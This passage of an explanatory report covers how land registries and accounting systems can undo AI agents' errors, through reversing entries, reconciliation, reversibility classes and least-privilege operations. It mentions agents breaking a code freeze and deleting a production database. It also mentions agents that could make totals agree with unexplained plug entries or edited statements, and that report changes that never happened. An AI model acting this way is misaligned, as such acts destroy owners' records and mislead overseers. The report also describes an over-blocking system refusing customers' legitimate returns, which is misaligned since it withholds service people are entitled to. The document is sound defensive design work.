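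English law also distinguishes a mistake in the register from a mistake in a deed. If a law firm's AI agent drafts a deed with the wrong boundary, both parties sign it, and the registry copies it correctly, the register contains no mistake in this sense, so the registrar cannot use these powers to correct the boundary. The parties would have to go to a court or, for some documents, a tribunal. A registry with full control of its own agent could therefore still hold errors that it has no power to correct.

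Rectification is slow on purpose. HM Land Registry normally notifies the owners and lenders a correction would affect, and they have until noon on the fifteenth working day to respond. If someone makes an objection that isn't groundless, the registrar cannot override it. The parties can try to agree, but if they fail, the case goes to the tribunal.

These steps protect owners against a hasty correction, but they leave a disputed entry in the register for weeks or months. In the meantime, an owner who suspects fraud can ask for a restriction, which requires a lawyer or other conveyancer to certify that the person who signed a deed is the registered owner. This might stop an impostor who pretended to be Anna, but it wouldn't stop Ben, because the agent's mistake had made him the registered owner.

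### Notes in the margin of civil registers

The rule for birth and death records in England and Wales is closer to the German one. Section 29 of the Births and Deaths Registration Act 1953 allows an authorised person to correct a clerical error. For an error of fact, such as the wrong date of death, two people who know the facts must make a formal declaration. The registrar then writes the correction in the margin and leaves the original entry unaltered.

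The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows these registers to be kept electronically, without a paper book. A paper register has a margin for corrections, and a clerk who crosses something out usually leaves it legible. In a database, a correction replaces the old value by default, so the designers of an electronic register have to preserve the original entry by recording each correction as a separate entry linked to it.

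French registrars use the margin of a birth record both for corrections and for later events in the person's life. They can correct purely clerical errors themselves, but other corrections generally need a court order. They also note marriage, divorce and death, so that a recent copy shows the person's current status. This depends on matching each event to the right person. If an agent added a death note to the record of a living person who shares the dead person's name, the living person would appear to be dead on the document they use to prove their identity.

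A false death entry differs from a wrong deletion in a land register because nobody can gain a lasting right to treat a living person as dead. The person can have the entry corrected at any time, but other organisations may already have copied it.

### Living people recorded as dead

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays public pensions, has measured how often this happens. It keeps a national file of deaths based on reports from states, families, funeral homes and others, although it is not a civil registry. It shares the data with other government agencies, and banks and insurers can get some of it.

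In March 2025, the SSA said that less than one-third of 1% of the death reports it receives need correcting. It receives about 3 million reports a year, so up to 10,000 living people a year could be wrongly recorded as dead. In 2011, the agency's inspector general reported that over three years the SSA had published the details of 36,657 living people as though they were dead, or about 12,000 a year.

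To correct the record, the person has to go to a local SSA office with current identification. After making the correction, the SSA can provide a letter for the person to show to banks, doctors and others, because their copies don't change automatically. A bank that has closed the person's account may not know about the mistake until the person shows it the letter.

At an error rate of one in 300, which would be good for many kinds of office work, the agent in the example register would get six or seven of its 2,000 daily changes wrong. Over a year of 250 working days, that would be more than 1,600 wrong changes.

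### Enforcing the rule on an agent

A registry can enforce the no-erasure rule without relying on the agent to obey it. If the agent's credential lets it add entries but not change or delete them, the database will reject any command to erase one. Replit's code freeze was not enforced this way. The restriction also has to cover the disks and backups that hold the record.

The append-only rule doesn't prevent false entries. A deletion note for the wrong mortgage is a new entry, so an append-only database accepts it. It would also have accepted the German registry's mistaken entry of one person as owner of the whole property. Staff could later see what had happened in either case, but by then an innocent buyer might own the property.

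The two German standards of proof would be a sensible model for an agent's permissions. A registry could require very strong evidence before an agent deletes a right and much less before it flags an entry as doubtful. Flags can also do damage, because a bank is unlikely to lend against a house when there is an objection to the owner's title. An agent that flagged thousands of titles by mistake could stop their owners from selling, so the registry would need to limit how many flags an agent can enter before a person reviews them.

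All of these correction procedures depend on people making mistakes slowly enough that officials can investigate each one before too many other people rely on it. An AI agent can make mistakes too quickly for that. In the example register, the agent misread forms for two hours and left 500 suspect changes. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 21 working days to check them, and any of those properties could be sold in the meantime. Unless the registry can flag the whole batch at once, it would have to slow the agent to a pace its staff can keep up with.

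## How financial ledgers reverse an entry, and when they cannot

Bookkeepers, like German land registrars, correct a wrong entry by adding another one. Ledger entries are amounts, so the second entry can cancel the first exactly. A bank can do this in its own books at any time, but it may not be able to recover money that has already left. Errors by an AI agent that only keeps accounts are therefore much easier to correct than errors by one that can also make payments.

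### A wrong posting and its reversal

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction changes at least two accounts, and the debits must equal the credits. In a bank's ledger, a debit to cash means the bank has more cash, and a credit to a customer's account means the bank owes that customer more. The opposite entries reduce these balances.

Suppose a customer named Adams deposits 10,000 in cash, and an AI agent credits the money to another customer, Adler. To correct this, the bank posts a reversing entry, a new entry that cancels the earlier one with opposite amounts. It then posts the deposit to Adams.

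| Line | Entry | Bank's cash | Owed to Adams | Owed to Adler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening balances | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | Wrong posting: debit cash 10,000, credit Adler 10,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | Reversing entry: debit Adler 10,000, credit cash 10,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | Correct posting: debit cash 10,000, credit Adams 10,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

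All four lines stay in the ledger, and their dates show how long Adler's balance was too high. If someone had changed the name on line 2 instead, the final balances would be the same, but the record of the error would be gone. That would matter if the bank had meanwhile paid Adler interest on the extra 10,000 or approved a loan because of it.

Posting a reversing entry leaves later entries in place, unlike restoring a backup. If each entry records who made it, software can therefore cancel a batch of an agent's wrong postings without changing those made by staff. An agent could reverse the wrong batch, but staff could then reverse the reversals.

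### Why balanced books can be wrong

On every line of the table, the bank's cash equals the total it owes the two customers, even on line 2, where the money is in the wrong account. Double entry catches an entry with a missing side or unequal amounts. It doesn't catch an entry for the wrong customer, an entry for a deposit that never happened, or a deposit that nobody entered. Accounting software usually rejects unbalanced entries, so most of the errors an agent gets into a ledger will leave it balanced.

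In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on bookkeeping tasks at invented companies, an agent compared a law firm's list of costs advanced for clients with the matching account in the main ledger. Both came to zero, so the agent concluded that no amount in the ledger needed correcting. But the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as its own expense, when it should have recorded them as costs to recover from clients. The two records matched because both omitted the fees. The agent had found the bills but had not opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees.

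### Laws against silent changes

Section 239 of the German Commercial Code prohibits changing an entry in a way that hides its original meaning or leaves it unclear whether the change was made at the start or later. According to the English translation in Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf's *German Commercial Code*, these prohibitions also apply to electronic books. Section 238 requires that an outside expert be able to trace each transaction from its origin through its processing. An agent that posted a correct total without linking it to an invoice could break Section 238 without changing any existing entry.

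Gesetze Bayern's *§ 46 Führung, Aufbewahrung, Vernichtung der Geschäftsbücher* requires Bavarian bailiffs to use permanent ink in their paper account books and leave no blank lines, presumably so that nobody can add an entry later. Anything they strike out must stay legible, as in the German land register.

In the United States, Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The rule currently lets them keep electronic records either in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which they can recreate the original record.

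The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains why the regulator added the audit trail as an option. Many firms kept an unalterable archive only to comply with the rule and did their business on another system. The regulator's staff also usually asked for records from the working system, because the archive was harder to search, and used the archive when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

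The Commission designed the two options to give the same level of protection. They may differ more with an AI agent, because an audit trail is useful only if the agent's credential doesn't let it change the trail. The rule also requires the identity of the individual who made a change only "if applicable", words the Commission added after a commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated system. A firm could perhaps comply by recording only the time of each change its agent made, but to find a bad batch it would also need to know which agent made each change and on what instruction.

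India requires companies that use accounting software to choose a program that records every change, with its date, in a log that nobody can disable, according to the text published by ICAI, the country's institute of chartered accountants. The requirement took effect in April 2023, and companies must keep the log for at least eight years. *Audit Trail*, a March 2026 article in the institute's journal, points out that companies can still delete entries as long as the log records the deletion.

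The article describes two limits of the legally required log that matter more once an AI agent has access. The accounting program's log may miss changes made directly in the database, so auditors should check the database's own log too. The law also requires the log to record changes to the books but not the creation of user accounts, so a company could give an AI agent an account with very broad permissions and the log need not show it.

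These laws, like the append-only rule for land registers, don't prevent false entries, and line 2 of the table would comply with all of them.

### Comparing the ledger with someone else's record

Reconciliation means comparing a ledger with a record that someone else keeps and explaining every difference. A company typically compares its cash account with its bank statement. Some differences are harmless, such as a payment that the company recorded on Friday and the bank processed on Monday.

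Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice twice but records only one of the payments in the ledger. The ledger's log correctly shows one entry, so an auditor who reads only the log finds nothing wrong, but the bank statement shows two payments. An outside record can reveal an event that never reached the ledger, which no internal log can do, however well the company protects it.

Whether a check finds an error depends on which outside record it uses. In the Adams and Adler example, a count of the bank's cash would match the expected 60,000 and miss the error. Adams's deposit slip would reveal it, and Adams would also see it when reading the next bank statement. A bank that sends statements in effect asks each customer to reconcile one small part of its ledger. Customers who gain money by mistake are less likely to complain, so this check works better for missing money than for extra money.

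An agent can also defeat reconciliation by removing a difference without explaining it. If it is told to clear an unexplained difference of 10,000, it can make the totals agree with what accountants call a plug, an entry of 10,000 to a miscellaneous account. If the agent works from a downloaded copy of the bank statement, it may be able to edit that too. The checking program should therefore get the statement directly from the bank, using a credential that the agent doesn't have.

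Frequent reconciliation matters more with an agent than with a clerk. If an agent posted 2,000 entries a day to a ledger, the pace of the example register, a monthly reconciliation would have to cover about 40,000 entries. A daily reconciliation would find an agent's misunderstanding when it had affected only one day's entries. Software can do most of the matching, and AI could help with the rest. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) finds that agents complete audit tasks much faster than auditors, but recommends using them as assistants under professional oversight.

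Land registers could use this method, at least partly. Nobody outside a registry keeps a full copy of who owns what, but each bank has its own list of the mortgages it holds. If the registry compared its entries with those lists every night, it could find a wrongly deleted mortgage before the owner sold the house, and it could also find any mortgage that an agent had invented.

### When a payment becomes final

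Settlement finality is the point after which a payment or transfer can no longer be revoked. When an agent makes a payment, its command creates an order at the paying bank, which sends the order to a payment system. The system moves money from that bank's account to the account of the recipient's bank, which then credits the recipient. With instant payments, this can take a few seconds.

The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 requires each payment system it covers to define the moment after which no participant can revoke an order. An order that enters the system before insolvency proceedings open stays binding even if the paying bank then fails. Insolvency law in some countries used to backdate a bankruptcy to the start of the day of the court's order, which could undo payments the bank had made that morning.

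Payment systems are designed to make payments final because banks use incoming money to make their own payments. Suppose Bank A pays Bank B 10 million, and Bank B uses it to pay Bank C. If Bank A could later take its payment back, Bank B might be unable to cover what it had already paid out. Other banks would then have to wait before relying on any incoming payment. Finality removes this risk, but it applies to mistaken payments as well as correct ones.

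For a similar reason, the law protects buyers who rely in good faith on a land register. But while a buyer who relied on the German register usually keeps the house, a person who receives money by mistake usually owes it back, even though the payment itself is final. The payer no longer controls the money but has a claim against the recipient for it.

The payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but the recipient's bank often needs its customer's consent. Under the UK's payment regulations, if a payer gives the wrong account number, the payer's bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If it fails, it must give the payer, on request, the information it has that could help them claim repayment. The payer can then sue the recipient. In English and German law, a recipient who honestly spent the money may have a defence, depending on what they spent it on.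 Suing is also of little use if the recipient has disappeared or has no money.

Some kinds of payment stay reversible for longer. When a company debits someone's account under Europe's main direct debit scheme, that person has eight weeks to claim the money back without giving a reason. The rules of the American ACH network, which carries most wages, let a sender reverse a duplicate payment or a wrong amount within five banking days, although the recipient's account may be empty by then. A company could limit an AI agent to these slower methods where suppliers accept them.

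### Correcting the books after the money has gone

If Adler had withdrawn all 40,000 before the bank noticed its mistake, the bank could still post the reversing entry. Adler's balance would then be minus 10,000. The books would be accurate again, but the bank would have a claim against Adler instead of cash, and it might never collect.

A reversing entry can even make the books less accurate. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 to the wrong supplier, and a manager tells it to undo the payment. The easiest way for the agent to comply may be to post a reversing entry in the company's own ledger. The ledger would then show 10,000 in cash that the company no longer has. The original cash entry was correct because the payment happened, so the company should keep it and record that the supplier owes it 10,000. Reconciliation with the bank would catch the false reversal, but until then someone might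 plan to spend the money.

### How well AI agents keep accounts

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, an early test released by the New York firm Penrose in 2025. Penrose gave AI models a year of financial data from a real software company and had them close the books each month, which means completing the entries, reconciling the accounts and finalizing the month's balances. It compared their results with a certified public accountant's. The strongest models stayed close to the accountant's figures at first, but their errors accumulated because each month started from the previous month's balances.

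Performance has risen quickly since then. Mercor, which created APEX-Accounting with the finance-software firm Ramp, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of the benchmark's tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that they scored about 37% on average and that most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and never took more than ten minutes. On well-defined tasks of medium length, AI is already more accurate than junior accountants, including the best one in the study.

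Small businesses may see similar results on routine work. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, tested an openly available model on his firm's books for one quarter. The model entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes, and the resulting tax return was 7 pence off. People had already found the invoices and written notes on anything the documents didn't explain, so the model had less to work out than a bookkeeper would.

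The full APEX-Accounting tasks, which Benchek and colleagues ran in July, are much harder. An agent has to find the relevant files, typically about seven, and resolve deliberate contradictions among them. Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine models, meeting 56.4% of the graders' criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and 93 of the 160 tasks were never fully solved by any model. The scores probably understate how well agents handle ordinary bookkeeping, because the designers selected for tasks on which three leading models did badly. Newer models would probably score higher.

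The kinds of error the models made are more useful to a registry than their scores. Benchek and colleagues attributed none of the 74 failures they examined from the three best models to misuse of the software. The models usually found the right documents but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. This resembles the Meißen case, where the registry relied on a deed that the ex-wife had not agreed to.

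*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, finds the same pattern. Among the strongest agents, misreading or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the faulty attempts, and building or delivering the spreadsheet incorrectly caused only 13%. Better models make far fewer technical slips but no fewer errors of reading or judgement. One typical misreading was to pay a full month's salary twice a month. In a ledger, both payments would balance, and the log would record them accurately.

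In *FinBalance* (2026), six models prepared balance sheets from sets of business documents, and the best got 46% exactly right. When an ordinary ledger program recalculated the figures and returned the differences to the models, the share of exact balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting inconsistencies in the documents. They may have put more effort into making the totals agree and less into checking whether the documents did.

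Agents may also reconcile too rarely if they can choose when to do it. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models ran a simulated company's finances and could take one action a month, such as raising money or closing the books. Human experts closed the books in about 94% of months, while the models did so in about 19%. A company that uses an agent should therefore put reconciliation on a fixed schedule.

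Some businesses already build agents for ledger work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents that clear open items in a company's general ledger and handle its depreciation entries, and others that only propose corrections. OpenAI's *Building an AI native finance function* describes the company's goal of a "zero-day close", in which its accounts are always reconciled and up to date. That could make errors much shorter-lived, as long as the reconciliation uses outside records.

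### Which actions need a check beforehand

Reversing entries work well for correcting AI agents' mistakes, because staff can cancel a whole batch at once. Outside reconciliation also works well, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. A company could reasonably let an agent post freely and check the results each day, provided the entries stay inside the ledger.

A daily check may come many hours after a payment has become final, so the company has to stop a wrong payment before the bank sends it. It could cap the amount, restrict the agent to known recipients, or have a second person release each payment, as many banks do.

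It isn't always obvious which entries lead to payments. In many companies, marking an invoice as approved only changes the ledger, but another program pays every approved invoice later that day. An agent can therefore trigger a payment without access to the bank account. The company would have to trace what other software does with each kind of entry and schedule its reconciliation before the payment run. The same problem arises in a land register if a lender's software releases a loan as soon as a mortgage appears there.

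Reconciliation relies on whoever finds a difference to use independent judgement and look for its cause, even when it would be easier to just make the totals agree. Accountants who make a false entry can lose their licence or be prosecuted. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and the *FinBalance* result suggests that some models become less alert to bad evidence when they are trying to make totals agree. Because agents don't yet reliably use independent judgement here, the agent that posts the entries should not also be the one that explains the differences.

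## Sorting an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them

A company that lets an agent post ledger entries freely but checks each payment first is already sorting actions by how hard they are to undo. A registry can do the same by assigning a reversibility class to every command an agent can issue. The class indicates whether someone can restore the earlier state exactly, repair only part of the harm, or repair none of it. The registry can then set permissions and approvals by class.

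### Making the list

The registry starts by listing every command the agent's credential allows, including those nobody expects the agent to use. PocketOS created its token for work on web domains, so a list based on that purpose would have left out the command that deleted the database.

An automated search for dangerous commands can miss most of the tools that could destroy something. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people went through 40 software projects that offer tools to AI agents and found 319 such tools. An automated search flagged only 54 of them, often missing tools that the software generated from a table or registered indirectly.

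Someone then writes down the effects of each command if it succeeds, including anything other software does as a result, such as paying an invoice the agent has marked as approved.

The list also needs to include who can undo the effect and how. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's staff could restore the database but the customer could not. Finally, the list needs to include how long the effect can be undone. At the time, Railway's 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made on its website, so the same deletion made through the API belonged in a different class.

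### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes and a default rule for each.

| Class | What it takes to undo the action | What the agent may do by default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state, which nobody outside has seen changed | Act, then notify |
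| R2, compensable | A known further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists, for example because the data is gone or an outsider has received it | Never act alone |

If an action has several effects, the one hardest to undo determines its class. A command the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

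The boundary between R1 and R2 matters most, because R1 actions are the only changes an agent may make without asking. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state must exist in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. Finally, the change must not have been seen, received or acted on by anyone outside.

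If the condition about authority is applied to the agent itself, giving the agent more write access moves more of its actions into R1. An agent that may cancel deletion notes could count its own mortgage discharges as restorable, while a more restricted agent would have to count them as R3. A registry can avoid this problem by applying the condition to its correction staff instead.

The condition about outsiders is hard to apply to a register that people can search. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications and judge the change itself by whether someone can restore the data, but they put any deliberate delivery of information to outsiders in R4. They acknowledge that clearer guidance is needed on how to distinguish the two.

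### How far to trust a label

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, with help from AI, from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a widely used standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They put 333 of the tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

MCP also lets a developer attach safety hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints on 481 tools into their own classes, and the result differed from their label for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints were stricter than the label for 85 of these and more lenient for 33. Ten tools with a read-only hint were labeled R4. Some disagreement was unavoidable, because developers cannot use the hints to mark an action as compensable.

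Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. The ratings matched the labels for 75, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. This is weak evidence about accuracy, since Sufi had co-written the study and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. But the sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, and Sufi rated only two tools R1. Sufi's ratings differed from the labels on who could carry out a recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change, which are two of the three conditions for R1. Anyone relying on an R1 label should therefore recheck those two conditions.

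A safeguard that otherwise works can fail if an action is labelled wrongly. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tests software that holds back irreversible actions until the agent's whole task is ready to become final. The test included 500 emails that should not have gone out, for instance because an earlier step had failed. The software stopped all 500 when email was labelled correctly, but let 300 through when it was labelled wrongly.

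Many tools have no label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that only 3.1% of 98,291 tools declared a destructive operation. Under the standard, software should assume that a tool without hints may be destructive, but Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that programs vary in how strictly they follow this. It also warns that a server can describe a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so it advises against relying on hints for guarantees.

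General-purpose labels also reflect general-purpose ideas of harm. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, the people checking the labels disagreed about whether five tools were destructive. They judged all five tools' actions reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project, but changing a name in a land register can take away someone's house.

A registry would do better to assign its own classes. Two people could classify each command separately and, where they disagree, use the higher class until a test on a copy of the register justifies the lower one. This would send some harmless actions for approval, which takes staff time, but classing a harmful action too low could do an owner much more harm.

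### Building in the undo beforehand

Some actions are restorable only if the software saves something first. Once an agent has deleted a database, nothing in the live system remains to rebuild it from. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, therefore build every tool in three parts:

1. **Prepare** runs immediately before the change and saves whatever an undo would need. For a database deletion, this is a copy of the structure and all the rows.
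2. **Execute** makes the change.
3. **Reverse** is a finished script that restores the earlier state. The surrounding software can run it without consulting the AI model.

CoAgent discards the saved copy when the agent's session commits. That suits its purpose of stopping agents from interfering with each other, but a registry would have to keep the copy much longer because people may discover a wrong entry weeks later.

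Lyu and colleagues accept that no script can reverse an email or a payment. Their system, CoAgent, marks the tools for these actions as unrecoverable and blocks an agent from using them until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has finished. This prevents the agent from paying on the basis of work that the system later reverses, but not from making a wrong payment because it misread an invoice.

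*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies a similar idea more broadly. Before any file deletion, overwrite, configuration change or database write, a separate process takes a snapshot of whatever the action would affect, and the agent can't skip this step. In the example of the merged banks, the snapshot would preserve the original loan date. As Fokou acknowledges, restoring it would not correct any outside system that had already received the new entry.

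An undo may also have a time limit that the agent's operator doesn't know about. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every call return its undo deadline along with its result. If the call sets off others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole chain. Suppose staff can cancel a mortgage discharge for 30 days, but the discharge also sends a message that the bank's system lets them recall for only 24 hours. The agent's operator would then see a 24-hour deadline. This design proposal would work only if the outside systems reported their deadlines.

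Staff also need to see which effects the software can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends marking each one on the screen for reversing an agent's work. A clerk who cancels a discharge would then know that someone still has to phone the bank.

Few agent systems offer a way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works, mainly about agents that keep information between tasks, and found a rollback mechanism in 27. That count combines mechanisms for restoring the agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task and undoing effects on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think it almost certainly overstates how many can undo outside effects, which a registry would worry about most. Ordinary databases have had rollback for decades, so a registry will probably get more of its protection from the database than from the agent software.

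### Eight acts in the example register

The table assumes that the example register uses deletion notes, lets a correction team cancel mistaken entries, and protects buyers who rely on it in good faith. It gives each act a technical class and a legal class. The technical class uses the five levels above and assumes that the correction team acts before anyone outside has relied on the change. The legal class is "full" if the person harmed can regain the same right and "partial" if they can get only a substitute, such as money.

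| Act | Technical class | Legal class | Undo window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft application | R1 | Full | Until someone submits it |
| Correct an owner's postal address | R1 | Full | Until the registry next sends a notice there |
| Discharge a mortgage | R1 | Full, then partial | Until a buyer or new lender relies on the discharge |
| Transfer ownership | R1 | Full, then partial | Until someone buys from the new owner or lends to them |
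| Issue a certificate | R4 | Partial | None after delivery |
| Release a payment | R3 | Partial | Until the payment is final, often within seconds |
| Update many titles at once | R2 | Same as for the most serious entry changed | 30 days, if the change log goes back that far, or less if someone relies on an entry |
| Delete a backup | R4 | Full, unless an owner later needs the backup as proof | None, unless the storage system delays deletion |

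An action's class depends on the register's own rules. Where only a court can reverse a transfer, as in Austria once the entry is complete, the transfer would be R3 from the start.

Correcting a postal address is usually trivial. But if notice of a correction to the register goes to the wrong address, the owner could miss the deadline to respond and lose part of their garden. The registry could reduce this risk by writing to the old address whenever an agent records a new one.

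A payment is R3 because the recipient may still return the money. Lyu and colleagues would call the payment unrecoverable. The difference matters little in practice here, since the agent would need approval either way.

The registry can give staff time to cancel certificates and payments by holding them in a queue before they go out. If a certificate is held until the evening, staff can withdraw it before anyone outside the registry sees it. Applicants would wait up to a day longer, which may be acceptable for a certificate but less so for a payment that a house sale depends on.

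The mass update is R2 because restoring the register to its earlier state would also remove later changes. Point-in-time recovery, which *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) lists among the common rollback features of databases, returns a database to a chosen earlier moment. If staff notice an hour after the update that all 400,000 titles have a wrong postcode, they can return the register to the minute before it. They would then lose about 300 later changes, 250 by the agent and 50 by staff, and would have to replay them from the log. A separate reversing change for each title would avoid that loss and bring the update closer to R1.

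### When a buyer relies on a discharge

Suppose on Monday the agent misreads a letter and adds a deletion note to Bank A's mortgage of 200,000. If the correction team cancels the note that afternoon, before anyone has searched the title, the bank loses nothing and the discharge is R1.

On Tuesday a buyer's lawyer searches the title and finds no current mortgage. The team can still cancel the note, but it should now warn the buyer, who may already have paid for a survey. The discharge is now R2 because correcting it has a modest cost.

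Three weeks later, the buyer becomes the registered owner, still unaware of the mistake. Under the rule of good-faith reliance, the buyer takes the house free of the mortgage. The bank can demand repayment from the borrower or seek compensation. Both remedies depend on other people, so the discharge has moved up two classes to R3, although the agent did nothing further.

Software can check for some of these changes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a way to undo each action before letting the agent carry it out. The system counts a conditional undo only if the current data meets the condition, and it scores a series of steps by the one that is hardest to undo. Before treating a discharge as R1, a registry could similarly check whether anyone has searched the title or applied to change it.

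That check can't show whether a buyer will appear next week, so the registry has to compare the undo window with the time it usually takes to notice a mistake. If staff compare every discharge with the bank's records the same evening, most discharges can fairly be labelled R1. If the registry normally learns of a wrong discharge when the bank complains months later, it should treat discharges as R3 from the beginning. Faster checking can lower an action's class even if the law and the software stay the same.

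Blocking every action that is hard to undo would stop much of a land registry's ordinary work, such as issuing certificates and transferring houses. An action's class should therefore determine how carefully someone checks it first. Kang and colleagues tested their system with six models, most of them small, on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. At the shop, the system often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are usually entitled to request. In one airline test, a version that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full system, so some of the benefit may have come simply from refusing changes.

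### Mistakes in assigning a class

The easiest mistake is to classify a command by its name. In SQL, a statement that begins with SELECT normally reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. During Waghmare and Sufi's review, an AI suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page, missing an option that writes the results to a file. What it takes to undo an action can depend as much on the circumstances as on the command. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, unsaved text in a plain form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An agent that closes a tab while filling in a registry's web form could therefore lose the draft or recover it, depending on the browser.

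*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers state when a tool changes data and update its description whenever the code changes. A registry should still run each command on a copy of its database and compare the data before and after. The comparison can reveal a hidden change to the register, but it may miss a message sent elsewhere.

An audit log can't undo a change by itself. A log entry such as "lender changed at 14:02 by agent 3" leaves out the previous lender, so staff can't restore the mortgage from it. A fuller log would contain the old entry and meet the first of the three conditions, but it wouldn't give anyone the authority to restore that entry, and it wouldn't reverse what a buyer had already done in reliance on the change. The registry needs the log to find the mistake and a working reversal procedure to correct it. *Evidence-Governed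 Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing that procedure and identifying the effects it can't reverse before deploying a changed agent.

Disclosure is easy to overlook because the data in the register may not change. Suppose an agent at a civil registry emails the wrong relative a birth record that reveals an adoption. The entries are still correct and the backups are intact, but nobody can make the relative forget about the adoption. Someone who looked only at the database would put this action in R0, when it belongs in R4. The registry should therefore also classify commands that read data, at least when the agent can send messages. Waghmare and Sufi let an organisation lower the class of some actions if it records a reason, but never for a disclosure.

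A fixed list of classes works reasonably well for human staff because they can use their judgement when a case doesn't fit. A clerk who knows that a house is about to be sold may double-check a discharge even if the manual treats it as easy to reverse. AI agents don't do this reliably, as Grigorev found when he lost his course platform. The software that applies the classes should therefore check for pending sales and other exceptions itself.

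## Limiting what the agent can write

An agent that can write directly to the database can skip checks made by the registry's software, such as the check for a pending sale before a mortgage discharge. The registry therefore has to limit what the agent's credential allows before its other rules can work. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its task needs.

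*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle at five levels. For an agent that discharges mortgages, the registry would decide which operations the agent can see, whether the current step calls for the one it picks, which title and mortgage it may name, how much of the title's data it gets back, and what a second agent may do if the first delegates part of the work. An agent working on an application for one house could then discharge a mortgage only on that house.

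Developers are often tempted to give an agent broad access at the start, because an agent is useful mainly for its flexibility. Tight limits can block legitimate work, so the same paper recommends measuring how often they do, as well as how many attacks they prevent. If a registry's limits block valid discharges every day, its staff will probably ask someone to loosen them.

### Registry operations instead of database commands

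The first choice is to give the agent a fixed list of operations, such as "discharge this mortgage on this title", instead of direct access to the database. The registry writes and tests a small program for each operation. To discharge a mortgage, the agent supplies the title number and the lender's letter, and the program checks that the mortgage is on that title and adds the deletion note.

Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested what happens when models write the database commands themselves. Their example database had six rules that it did not enforce, such as a limit of five students per adviser. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL for one change under each rule, five times each. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers contained any check. The models could hardly have guessed the limit of five,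 but they also left out checks for duplicate ID numbers, which most developers would expect.

Stating the rules in the prompt helped only partly. In 40 of the 60 answers, the command did nothing if the change would break a rule, but it raised no error. An agent using such a command could report that it had discharged a mortgage when the register hadn't changed. Another 15 checked the rule first and raised an error if the change would break it, four had no check, and one was empty.

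Checking before writing can also fail when two changes arrive together. Suppose a land title may have only one first-ranking mortgage. If two agents check at the same time, both can find none and each add one. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a general protection against this, but only one of the 60 answers used it.

Kalumin and Deshpande conclude that the rules belong in the database, or in a standard layer that every change has to go through. A registry's list of operations is one such layer. If nobody has built an operation for a case, the agent can't handle it and staff have to. The list also can't detect whether the agent misread the lender's letter.

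### Proposals in a queue

The registry can restrict the agent further by letting it write only to a separate table of proposals. Another program, with its own credential, copies accepted proposals into the register. As with certificates held until the evening, staff can withdraw a waiting proposal before anyone outside the registry relies on it, even if it would transfer a house. In England and Wales, registration takes effect from the time of the application, so applicants need not lose their place because a proposal waits a few hours.

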